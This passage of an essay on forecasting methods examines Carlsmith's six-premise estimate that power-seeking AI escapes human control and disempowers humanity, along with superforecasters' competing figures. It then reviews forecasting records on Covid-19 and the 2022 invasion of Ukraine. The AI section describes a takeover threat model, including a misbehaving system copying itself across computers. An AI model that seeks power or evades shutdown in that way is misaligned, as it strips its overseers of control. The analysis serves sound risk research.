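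Much of the argument about AI concerns whether it is a broken leg, a case that should override the harmless record of earlier technologies. Worried people say it is, because none of those technologies could make plans or outthink its makers. Skeptics have heard similar claims about other inventions. Meehl's test can't settle the matter, because if an earlier warning of human extinction had come true, no one would be left to record it. The answer therefore depends on arguments about how AI would behave, and whether they show that its ability to plan and outthink its makers bears on the outcome as directly as a broken leg bears on a trip to the movies.

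### Carlsmith's six premises

One way to organize those arguments is as a chain of premises. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that AI systems would escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. His six premises concern AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power over people would help it carry them out. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

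In 2022 and 2023 the company Good Judgment had superforecasters review the report and estimate the same probabilities. They worked alone at first and then debated on a shared platform. Carlsmith published the medians of their final forecasts in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The columns headed "so far" multiply each set of figures down to that row:

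| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
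| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith reported about 5%, so his multiplication is right. By May 2022 he had raised the estimate to more than 10%. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the potential value of humanity's future. This does not require extinction, so his 5% is not directly comparable with the 0.38% and 3% from the XPT.

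The table shows where the two sides disagree. They nearly agree on the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, at 14% and 10%. Carlsmith's final figure is about 25 times the superforecasters', and the last two premises account for a factor of 19. If both sides had given only a final number, nobody could have known that they differed mainly over whether humanity could recover from such a disaster and how bad it would be to lose power permanently.

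Carlsmith points out that the second of these is largely a question of values, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. A good breakdown lets people handle such questions separately. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. Researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points. They combined the ratings with equal weights and identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them seriously. All sides accepted it.

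### What multiplication can hide

The superforecasters' own overall estimate for the six premises was 1%, about five times the 0.2% product in the table. The two figures can differ without anyone being inconsistent, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose one forecaster rates two premises at 10% and 90%, a second rates them at 90% and 10%, and a third rates both at 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. The 0.2% figure may therefore be one that few of the superforecasters would accept as their view.

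The gap could also come from a bias that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a long chain of premises lowers the estimate. One cause is that people struggle to imagine the earlier premises being true when judging later ones. If two premises each have a 50% chance of being true, and are either both true or both false, the chance that both are true is 50%. A forecaster who forgets the connection will multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%.

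People are also reluctant to give a premise a probability close to 100%. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give a six-step argument more than 53%, however strong it is. The risk estimate then depends heavily on which outcome the steps lead to. At 80% per step, catastrophe is 26% likely if it requires six things to go wrong, but 74% likely if survival requires six things to go right.

Carlsmith raises these problems himself. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak test, since he was already used to thinking with the original six. He also replied to the objection in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, saying that leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things it requires. Both points are sound. Someone who estimates "10%" directly may never have noticed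 that the scenario includes a failure to respond to a trillion-dollar disaster.

A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, because someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as people using AI to seize power themselves. If those had a separate 5% chance, the total would rise from about 5% to nearly 10%.

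Small errors in the premises also multiply. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by a fifth (from 40% to 48%, for example) takes the result from 5.1% to 12.8%. When he used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Writing out the premises does not remove the inconsistency that Meehl and Dawes found in human judges if the same person supplies every number by intuition.

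The wording of a question can matter as much as its structure. In a separate set of questions, the same project's superforecasters gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, would exist by 2070, though they had given 80% to Carlsmith's first premise. The definitions differ, so both answers can be right, but Carlsmith wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives about 2.4%, more than twice their 1% for the six premises, though the later date explains some of the increase.

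### From parole boards to AI

Burgess knew which of his 1,000 men had reoffended, so he could have discarded his sum of points if it had failed to separate them from the rest. Researchers since then have kept the formulas that worked. Carlsmith's product and Yudkowsky's far higher estimate can't be tested this way, because there are no outcomes to check them against. Recht notes that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, neither professional judgment nor a formula will help. A first encounter with AI more capable than people may well be such a case.

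Another difference is that Dawes's formulas add their inputs, while Carlsmith multiplies his probabilities. In a sum, the other predictors can outweigh an error in one, and most reasonable weights give similar answers. In Carlsmith's product, replacing his 40% for the fifth premise with the superforecasters' 5% cuts the result by a factor of eight. The finding that rough weights hardly matter therefore does not apply to rough probabilities.

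Dawes also measured success by correlation, which measures discrimination but not calibration. Doubling every applicant's predicted chance of success would leave the correlation unchanged. This is harmless in admissions, because the committee only needs to identify the best applicants. But a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety needs to know whether the risk is nearer 5% or 0.2%, which even a good ranking can't show.

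Defenders can reply that Dawes recommended formulas even where nobody can measure the outcome. An admissions committee, for example, wants to know who will have a fulfilling career, which nobody can observe for 20 years and perhaps not even then. Dawes still suggests adding up test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. When critics object that the studies covered only short-term outcomes, he answers that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that nobody has given a reason why intuition should lose less accuracy than a formula.

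This is a good argument for preferring a structured guess to an unstructured one. Simple algorithms also outperformed individual forecasters on questions from the XPT that have since resolved. But the better of two methods can still be bad. A dean once dismissed Dawes's formula because its correlation with later success was only 0.4, against 0.2 for the committee, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes had the students' results, so he could answer that the formula explained 16% of the variation and the committee 4%, but nobody can calculate either percentage for forecasts of AI catastrophe.

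The research on formulas therefore supports asking every forecaster the same questions in the same order and requiring them to write down each step. It gives no reason to trust the final estimate, whether that is 5%, 1% or 0.2%. An official who reads Carlsmith's table this way would spend more time on the fifth premise than on the final probability, and would ask what could stop a trillion-dollar AI disaster from getting worse. Researchers can already study parts of that question, for instance by testing whether companies and governments could shut down a misbehaving system that had copied itself to many computers.

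## How forecasters did on Covid-19

Nobody can check Carlsmith's six probabilities against an outcome, so defenders of AI risk estimates look to forecasts of other events that seemed unprecedented when they happened, of which Covid-19 is one of the most important. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022), the company's review of its own forecasts, describes superforecasters as exceptionally accurate on eight of nine questions, "even during the unprecedented and uncertain early part of 2020". If that accuracy is typical, the skill they showed on IARPA's questions extends to at least one kind of global disaster.

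### 200,000 cases by 20 March

The main early test was Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported...* (2020), which asked the public on 28 January how many cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would report by 20 March 2020. The WHO's count was then 2,798. The five possible answers ranged from "less than 10,000" to "more than 200,000". The count passed 200,000 on 19 March, which settled the question.

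The final forecast of 100% for the correct answer on the public page comes from the site's 831 ordinary participants, when the answer was already known or nearly known. The superforecasters answered separately. By then, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, they also included the best few forecasters from the public site.

Two accounts of the superforecasters' forecast of Covid-19 case numbers seem to contradict each other. Law (2020) counted it as a success in a Time article, *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*. The superforecasters had predicted in early February that there would be between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, and the world reached 200,000 one day before the deadline. Scott Alexander counted it as a miss in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, because on 20 February they gave only a 3% chance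 to more than 200,000 cases. The Winton Centre's *New blog* gives the same 3% and adds that the forecasters saw no reason to change it two weeks later.

Both accounts are accurate. Law reported the range the forecasters thought most likely, and Alexander reported the probability they gave to what happened. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that the probability of 100,000 to 200,000 cases peaked at 96% in early March, which left at most 4% for everything else. Cases passed 200,000 one day early, so the favored range was wrong.

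By 13 March, two days after the WHO declared a pandemic, the superforecasters had raised the chance of more than 200,000 cases to 13%. The table scores both forecasts as answers to the yes-or-no question of whether the count would exceed 200,000, and compares them with two people who knew nothing about the virus:

| Chance given to more than 200,000 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
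| 3% (superforecasters, 20 February) | 0.94 | −3.51 |
| 13% (superforecasters, 13 March) | 0.76 | −2.04 |
| 20% (someone who treats all five ranges as equally likely) | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 50% (someone who tosses a coin) | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The 3% forecast scores 1.88 on Good Judgment's 0-to-2 scale. The company says a score above 0.6 means the forecasters were confident in the wrong outcome.

The forecast was in some ways better than its score. China had reported about 24,000 cases in early February, and the forecasters correctly expected the total to grow at least fourfold in six weeks. They missed the right range by only a day, but the Brier score gives no credit for being close. Events with a 3% chance should happen now and then, so a single one is weak evidence about calibration.

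The 13% is harder to excuse. The WHO had counted 125,288 cases by 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before, an increase of 5.9%. Epidemics tend to grow by a percentage, and growth at that rate would have brought the total to about 198,000 by 20 March. Adding 7,000 cases a day would have left it well below 200,000, but daily additions had just risen from 5,000 to 7,000. Someone who made this calculation on 13 March could reasonably have put the chance near 50%.

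Other early forecasts were also too optimistic. In late February, Good Judgment Open asked how many people the virus would have killed by 1 June. *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World...* (2020) records that the answer "more than 5,500" proved correct by 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline. In the 6 March edition of *Superforecaster Fridays*, superforecasters gave a 51% chance that the eurozone economy would not shrink in any quarter through the end of 2020. Good Judgment reported that they put the chance of a US recession at 36% that month, up from 18% in January. Both economies shrank sharply that spring.

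Alexander does not blame the forecasters. He concludes from the stock market's record high on 12 February that nobody could easily have predicted the scale of the pandemic then. He blames journalists and officials for waiting for proof, because he thinks even a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands was reason enough to prepare. He praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called for preparations against Ebola in 2014 and against the coronavirus in February 2020. Ebola infected about 30,000 people, far fewer than the million in a projection she had quoted, but Alexander thinks she was right to raise the alarm both times.

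This is a good argument for acting on rough probabilities, and it also applies to AI. But the probability has to be high enough to prompt action. An official who heard "3%" in February could easily have felt reassured, especially since the number referred to one count on one date rather than the chance of a worldwide disaster.

### What disease experts expected

Experts as well as superforecasters underestimated the virus. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed American specialists in modeling infectious disease every week from 18 February to 11 May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, about 19 in a typical week. They answered 73 questions, 48 of which could later be checked against what happened. McAndrew and Reich combined the experts' probabilities into one forecast by averaging them with equal weights.

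They compared the experts with an imaginary "unskilled forecaster", who spreads probability evenly over the possible answers. The measure is

Relative skill = (probability the expert gave to the true answer ÷ probability the unskilled forecaster gave it) − 1

If a question has four possible answers, the unskilled forecaster gives each 25%. An expert who gave the right answer 40% has a relative skill of 0.6, and one who gave it 10% has −0.6. For questions with numerical answers, the unskilled forecaster's range ran from the lowest to the highest value that any expert had suggested. The experts' answers set that range, so the baseline is somewhat less unskilled than its name implies.

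The typical expert still did worse than this baseline at predicting the number of confirmed US cases by the end of the week in each of the first five weeks, but did better in seven of the last eight. On average, the pooled forecast was 51% too low in the first four surveys and within about 3% of the true number in the other nine. From 9 March, the experts received weekly feedback on their earlier answers. They also had more data by then, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from feedback.

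The fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, included one of the worst misses. The experts' average estimate for US cases by 29 March was about 20,000, but the true figure was over 120,000. Only three of the 18 experts gave a range that included it. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* at first took this as a sign of bad calibration, because if each expert is 80% sure of their range, about 14 of the 18 ranges should contain the true figure.

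A reader pointed out the mistake in judging the experts by how many of them were wrong. The size of their error is better evidence against them, because people who see the same evidence tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose that 18 people each give a range with an 80% chance of containing the next roll of a 100-sided die, and all choose 10 to 90. If the die lands on 95, all 18 are wrong, although each is perfectly calibrated. Their calibration can be judged only over many different questions.

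The same experts did better at forecasting deaths. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of Covid-19, their pooled forecast put the chance of more than 250,000 US deaths by the end of the year at about 45%. The count reached 336,802. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The experts' pooled forecasts were still too low in all five surveys that covered deaths, but their 90% ranges were wide (from 6,000 to over a million at first) and always included the true number.

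### Experts and the public

Experts could forecast the pandemic badly and still do better than other people. Recchia, Freeman and David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, tested this in Britain in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). They surveyed 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers and clinicians whom they had recruited through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists.

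Everyone answered four questions about the end of 2020. They gave a best estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth:

| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges that held the outcome | Public's ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
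| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

Overall, the outcome fell within the experts' ranges 44% of the time and within the public's 12% of the time. For members of the public who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test, the figure was 16%, so being good with numbers did not make up for lacking knowledge of the subject.

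The difference between the groups is good evidence that expertise helped, because both answered the same questions at the same time. The evidence that the experts were overconfident is weaker, for the reason the die illustrates. The survey asked only four questions, all about one epidemic, and for three of them the researchers had to estimate the "true" answer from a model of how deadly the virus was. The survey was also informal, and the experts answered quickly. Still, a typical expert expected 30,000 British deaths in 2020, and the country recorded more than twice as many.

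Recchia and colleagues warn against concluding that experts would also beat practiced forecasters. The members of the public in their study had no forecasting experience, whereas superforecasters and regular Metaculus users have a lot.

### Metaculus against the epidemiologists

The best chance to compare practiced forecasters with experts came in late April, when Metaculus users started answering some of the questions in McAndrew and Reich's weekly surveys. Metaculus published its own comparison. On four questions with a fixed set of answers, such as how many confirmed cases the US would have on 10 May, its users had an average Brier score of 0.30 and the experts 0.66. On four others, which asked for a number, the median forecast was off by 11% for Metaculus users and 26% for the experts.

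Eight questions are too few to settle the matter. It also weakens the result that Metaculus left out a ninth question, on which the experts did better, because its wording was ambiguous. Some users thought it asked for the number of cases on 26 April, and others for the number shown on a website at four o'clock that afternoon, which was the previous day's. Including it changes the average Brier scores to 0.46 for Metaculus and 0.68 for the experts, so Metaculus still leads.

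Most of the gap on the numerical questions comes from a forecast of new daily cases in Georgia. Experts had predicted 1,044 if the state loosened its restrictions and 487 if it did not. Metaculus compared the outcome, 659, with the first prediction, but McAndrew and Reich judge that the second scenario was closer to what Georgia did. Without the Georgia question, the average errors are 13% for Metaculus and 15% for the experts.

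The experts were also closer on a longer forecast. In early May their median forecast for US deaths by the end of the year was 256,000, compared with 197,000 for Metaculus users. Practiced amateurs may have been better at predicting the next week's numbers and specialists better at predicting the epidemic's longer course, though one pair of forecasts is not enough to establish this.

Later studies compared groups of people with computer models. For *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), McAndrew, Codi and colleagues collected forecasts from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open in the first half of 2021 and added them to an average of the models that US health agencies were using. This improved predictions of cases two or three weeks ahead but made little difference for deaths. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes a similar pattern in Germany, Poland and Britain,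 where people tended to beat the models on cases but did worse than the models' combined forecast on deaths. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so a model can calculate them from recent case counts, while the number of new cases depends more on what people and governments do.

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* found that a small crowd combining experts and non-experts did better than either group alone. The crowd was still overconfident, since its 90% ranges for cases two weeks ahead contained the outcome only 69% of the time. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew and Majumder, 2024) reports that individuals again underestimated the outbreak when forecasting mpox in 2022, although their combined forecast beat three simple models at two to eight weeks ahead.

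### Deaths, vaccines and baseball

By April, superforecasters took the virus much more seriously. *Monte Carlo simulation to estimate American deaths from COVID-19* (ryanberckmans, 2020), a programmer's notes, records their forecasts of US deaths by 31 March 2021. On 4 April, when about 8,000 Americans had died, they gave a 6% chance to fewer than 35,000 deaths, 69% to between 35,000 and 350,000, and 25% to more than 350,000. The toll was already 480,000 in early February 2021, according to Reason's *The Best Forecast of COVID-19's Impact Suggests Post-Pandemic Normality Is in Sight*. The superforecasters had therefore given a 25% chance to what happened, which is far better than 3%, but the range they thought most likely was again too low.

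The company gives a more flattering account in Luckbox's *The Cost of Overconfidence*, which says that superforecasters gave a 99% chance to more than 200,000 US deaths, a number many people found excessive at the time. The article doesn't say when they made this forecast. If the forecast covers the same period, it must be later than 4 April, because anyone who gives a 6% chance to fewer than 35,000 deaths can give at most 94% to more than 200,000. The date matters because a 99% forecast would have been impressive in May but almost worthless by September, when the toll was close to 200,000.

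Metaculus users also had to keep raising their forecasts. Late in 2020, when 285,000 Americans had died, they expected about 500,000 deaths by the end of 2021. By early February they expected almost 690,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday* reported. The actual toll was over 800,000.

Superforecasters were too pessimistic about vaccines. Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020) reported in late May that they gave a 9% chance that a vaccine would be widely available before April 2021. Saloni Dattani, a researcher and forecaster who wrote about the question for UnHerd (2020), puts their average forecast that month at 5%. The average rose to 70% in September and 98% in December. By April 2021, tens of millions of Americans had received a vaccine.

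A rise this large suggests that the first number was too low, even though forecasters should change their minds when trial results come in. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance should expect to reach 98% later no more than about one time in twenty, because a forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that might follow it. Dattani suspects that the forecasters relied on how long vaccines normally take to develop. That base rate was a poor guide when governments were spending record sums and companies were running several stages of testing at once. She had seen reasons for optimism in the spring, including that most patients' immune systems cleared the virus on their own.

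Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious disease expert, said in late May 2020 that there was a "good chance" of a vaccine by the end of the year. Law's article in Time opens with a superforecaster who respected Fauci but thought mid-2021 was more realistic. A vaccine was available by the end of 2020, so Fauci's estimate was closer.

Fauci did less well on sports. In April he implied that there might be no professional baseball or football that year. Superforecasters thought from the start that one of the two leagues would begin its season in June or July. Their reasons were that the leagues had a lot of money at stake and that baseball had resumed in South Korea. The American baseball season began on 23 July, and the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.007 on the scale from 0 to 2.

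Good Judgment's review covered nine questions about reopening. Superforecasters scored below 0.2, which the company considers accurate, on all but the question of when fans would return to German soccer matches. They favored the right answer to that question from early July, but abandoned it in August when Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out an early return. Clubs admitted some fans in September anyway.

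The scores are very good, but the company chose these nine questions from more than 40 it had asked about Covid-19. It also compares the forecasts with newspaper stories rather than other people's probabilities. The questions suited its forecasters, too. Tetlock told Time that experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger" but might adapt less nimbly as the crisis developed. Another Good Judgment executive said that superforecasters excel at predicting how people and governments will respond. A theme park's reopening date, for example, depends mainly on familiar things such as money, politics and public pressure, even if the virus that closed it is new.

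### Whether a pandemic is a novel event

In a University of Cambridge news release quoted in CIDRAP's *Experts' COVID predictions imperfect but better than public's*, Recchia called Covid-19 a "brand-new disease" and said predicting its course so early was extremely hard. But influenza alone had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, a base rate of about 4% a year. Scientists also knew how respiratory viruses spread and had watched the related disease SARS break out in 2002. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no earlier cases to count and no comparable theory.

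Forecasters had precedents for Covid-19, but they still had to decide which one to use. SARS killed fewer than 800 people before health authorities stopped it, while the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions. In early 2020, the choice between these two affected a forecast more than any later refinement did. If Dattani is right about the cause, the vaccine forecasts went wrong in a similar way.

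The pandemic record partly supports defenders of AI risk estimates. Practiced forecasters did about as well as specialists on short-range questions about a new disease, and specialists clearly beat the public. But these successes came mostly after March 2020, when forecasters had daily counts and could see within a week how wrong they had been. Estimating the risk of extinction from AI is more like forecasting the pandemic in January and February, when there was little evidence and both superforecasters and disease experts badly underestimated how serious it would become.

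Forecasters don't always guess too low, so officials can't simply adjust the numbers upward. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014, experts mostly predicted too many deaths. Only 37% of published forecasts came within 50% of the true figure, and even some of the "best case" scenarios were too high. Some Covid-19 models also predicted too many deaths. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) cite one that predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, when 896 people actually died.

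## How forecasters did on the invasion of Ukraine and later surprises

Defenders of numerical risk estimates also point to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, which many experts had thought unlikely. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), which announced a forecasting tournament on the war, reports that the site's forecast rose from 35% in December to 89% two days before the attack. This was a real achievement, but the forecast was mediocre for most of the period, and once the war began the same crowd of forecasters expected Kyiv to fall.

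### The weeks before the invasion

On 11 December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The table compares Metaculus's forecasts with those of Manifold, a play-money market, and of several people who gave dated numerical forecasts. Clay Graubard, who runs a forecasting website, described his forecasts to 80,000 Hours (2022). The figures for Manifold, Scott Alexander and the political writer Richard Hanania come from Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

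| Date | Metaculus | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | |
| 1 January | | Graubard 62% |
| 18 January | 52% | |
| 31 January | 44% | Alexander 40–50% |
| 2 February | 49% | Hanania 65%, Graubard 88% |
| 12 February | 65% | Graubard above 90% |
| 14 February | | Manifold 36% |
| 19 February | 75% | |
| 22 February | 89% | In the last days: Graubard 99%, Hanania 95%, Manifold about 50% |

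Readings of the Metaculus graph differ by a few points, and another reading puts the forecast at 70% on 11 February. The forecast fell in the second half of January, while American and Russian officials were negotiating. Graubard lowered his own forecast because of those talks and raised it again when they failed.

Metaculus also calculated a version of the forecast that gave extra weight to people with good track records. This weighting usually helps, but about a week before the invasion it produced a worse forecast, 65% compared with 79% for the plain median of the crowd.

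Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) gives the crowd a score of −6.1. If the event happens, a constant forecast p scores 100 × (1 + log₂ p), so someone who answered 50% every day would have scored 0. The crowd did about as well as someone who answered 48% every day, because its high forecasts in February did not quite make up for its low ones in December and January. The early forecasts may still have been reasonable, since Russia may not have decided to invade by then, and 35% is a high probability for a major war.

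Other platforms are harder to compare because they asked different questions. INFER, which the US government largely funded, asked whether at least 50,000 Russian troops would enter Ukraine by the end of 2022. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) gives the 174 participants' final forecast as 89%. The question stayed open until 28 February, so that figure may date from after the invasion. On Good Judgment Open, Nick-Nolan's *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO and/or a...* (2021) asked whether NATO or one of its members would, within five months, accuse Russia of invading. The final forecast was 100%, which also doesn't show what people expected beforehand.

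A later end date gives an invasion more time to happen, so a forecaster with the same beliefs should give a higher probability. Alexander points out that this matters less if Russia could not have kept its troops at the border for long, because nearly all the risk would then have fallen in the first few months. He thought Metaculus looked better than Good Judgment's superforecasters, but could not tell whether its users had forecast better or had answered a more favorable question. The superforecasters reacted most to news, while INFER's forecast rose slowly.

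At least one superforecaster agrees that he did badly. Robert de Neufville told 80,000 Hours that when a colleague asked him in January about an invasion, he basically answered, "I don't think it makes sense. So probably not." He calls this mirror imaging, or assuming that other people see a situation as you do. He changed his mind when Russia took steps that would be excessive for a bluff, such as moving blood supplies to the front.

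### What everyone else expected

Much of the public thought war was likely in January 2022, while Metaculus's forecast was below 50% at the end of that month. Euronews (2022) reported on a survey of more than 5,500 people in seven European Union countries, taken in the last ten days of January, in which majorities in six of the countries thought Russia would invade Ukraine that year. In *Daily Survey* (2022), a poll of 1,000 American adults from the same month, 62% thought an invasion within two years was very or fairly likely, and 13% thought it unlikely.

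These percentages are shares of people, though, not probabilities. If everyone put the chance of an invasion at 51%, a poll could find that 100% expected one. The polls show that most people leaned the right way, but not how strongly.

Scholars of international relations leaned the same way. For *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (2022), Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues asked 378 of them between 16 December and 31 January whether Russia would use force against Ukrainian troops, or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating, within a year. Of these, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% said they did not know. The poll did not ask about a full-scale invasion, as Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* (2022) notes, so someone who expected only a skirmish would also have said yes.

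Most experts who published predictions about a full-scale invasion of Ukraine got it wrong. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* reviews what academics, think tanks and regional specialists wrote from late 2021 until the invasion, and finds that most thought it improbable because Russia would suffer heavy casualties, sanctions and isolation. The Institute for the Study of War, for example, forecast that President Vladimir Putin was "very unlikely" to invade. The experts were right about the consequences but underestimated how willing Putin's government had become to take risks and how badly it would misjudge those consequences. Some specialists did better, including researchers at German think tanks and universities who warned of an attack throughout the crisis.

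US intelligence had publicly warned of an invasion before either Metaculus or INFER opened its question. In early December it reported that Russia had plans to invade with 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022, and on 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack. Forecasters were therefore partly judging how far to trust American officials, whose agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. Hanania says he got the forecast right by deciding that US intelligence was probably correct. So amateurs who predicted the invasion were agreeing with people who had secret information, not seeing something those people had missed.

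The forecasts were still useful to people who did not know whom to believe. One Metaculus user wrote that they moved from Kyiv to Lviv, in western Ukraine, on 13 February entirely because of the site's estimates. The forecast was about 65%, but even 30% would have been high enough to justify the move.

### The forecast that Kyiv would fall

On the first day of the war, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would take Kyiv by 1 April as high as 90%. On 28 February it was still 69%, and Manifold gave 54% to a similar question. Kyiv never fell. Alexander listed other forecasts that day, and the answers to several of them are now known:

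| Forecast on 28 February 2022 | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv falls by 1 April | 69% | No | 0.48 |
| At least three of six large cities fall by 1 June | 71% | No | 0.50 |
| Russia invades another country in 2022 | 12% | No | 0.01 |
| Putin is still president a year later | 71% | Yes | 0.08 |
| Volodymyr Zelensky is still Ukraine's president on 22 April | 42% | Yes | 0.34 |

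The average is 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. The Zelensky forecast came from Polymarket, a prediction market, and the others came from Metaculus. Three of the five forecasts depended largely on how well the Russian army would fight, so their misses are closer to one large error than to three separate ones.

Experts had made the same error. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls their judgments about the two armies "wildly at variance with reality" and finds their certainty just as remarkable. De Neufville had heard that the US government expected Kyiv to fall within four days. He says he mostly accepted the experts' view because he did not know enough to evaluate it. Generalists who rely on specialists in this way will share their mistakes.

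Some forecasters avoided this error by counting past cases. Sempere (2022), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, describes a Metaculus user called Joker who noticed that sieges usually last longer than a month and gave Kyiv's fall a 1% chance when the crowd was at about 65%. Another user found that larger cities tend to hold out longer. Joker's 1% may have been overconfident, since a government can surrender without a siege, as Kabul's effectively did in 2021. But the base rate correctly suggested that Kyiv would hold out, contrary to expert opinion.

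The forecast then fell almost every day, reaching 14% on 14 March, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022). Alexander found this suspicious, because if forecasters can see that their number will be lower tomorrow, they should lower it today. A reader replied that a forecast with a deadline should fall while nothing happens, because less time remains. This explains part of the decline. If the danger had been the same every day, 69% with 32 days left would have shrunk to 48% with 18 days left. The rest of the drop, from 48% to 14%, came from news that Russia was doing badly, and forecasters may have been slow to take it into account.

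Forecasters who had the same news could also disagree widely. A week later, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) compared two almost identical questions about whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv. The probability was 52% on one market and 92% on Metaculus.

Being right about the invasion did not help people predict how the war would go. The military strategist Edward Luttwak saw that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine and concluded that it would not try. Hanania and Anatoly Karlin, a Russian nationalist writer, expected the invasion but thought Ukrainian resistance would be weak, and Karlin predicted that it would collapse within a week.

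### What a single outcome can show

Suppose one forecaster had given the invasion a 70% chance and another 40%. Russia invaded, so their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.36, and the first forecaster is ahead by 0.27. If Russia had not invaded, their scores would have been 0.49 and 0.16, and the first forecaster would have been behind by 0.33.

The 0.27 lead in Brier score is weak evidence that the forecaster who said 70% understood the situation better than the one who said 40%. The invasion was 1.75 times as likely under the 70% estimate as under the 40% estimate (0.7 ÷ 0.4), so someone who had thought the two equally credible should now give the 70% estimate a 64% chance of being the better one. Even if 40% had been exactly right, the forecaster who said 70% would have scored better four times out of ten.

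One event counts much more against someone who was nearly certain it wouldn't happen. If the other forecaster had said 2%, the ratio would be 35 to 1, and the same calculation would give 97%. The invasion is therefore good evidence against analysts who ruled it out, but we can't tell from it whether Metaculus's 44% in late January was too low.

To separate the forecasters at 70% and 40%, one would have to ask them many questions. Assume that they disagree in the same way each time and that 70% is correct. The better forecaster then gains 0.7 × 0.27 − 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.09 per question on average. But the result of a single question varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.275. Over n questions, the uncertainty in the average gain shrinks to 0.275/√n. The last column shows how many questions it takes for the expected gain to be twice this uncertainty, a common standard for ruling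 out luck:

| Forecasts compared | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it does not | Average gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
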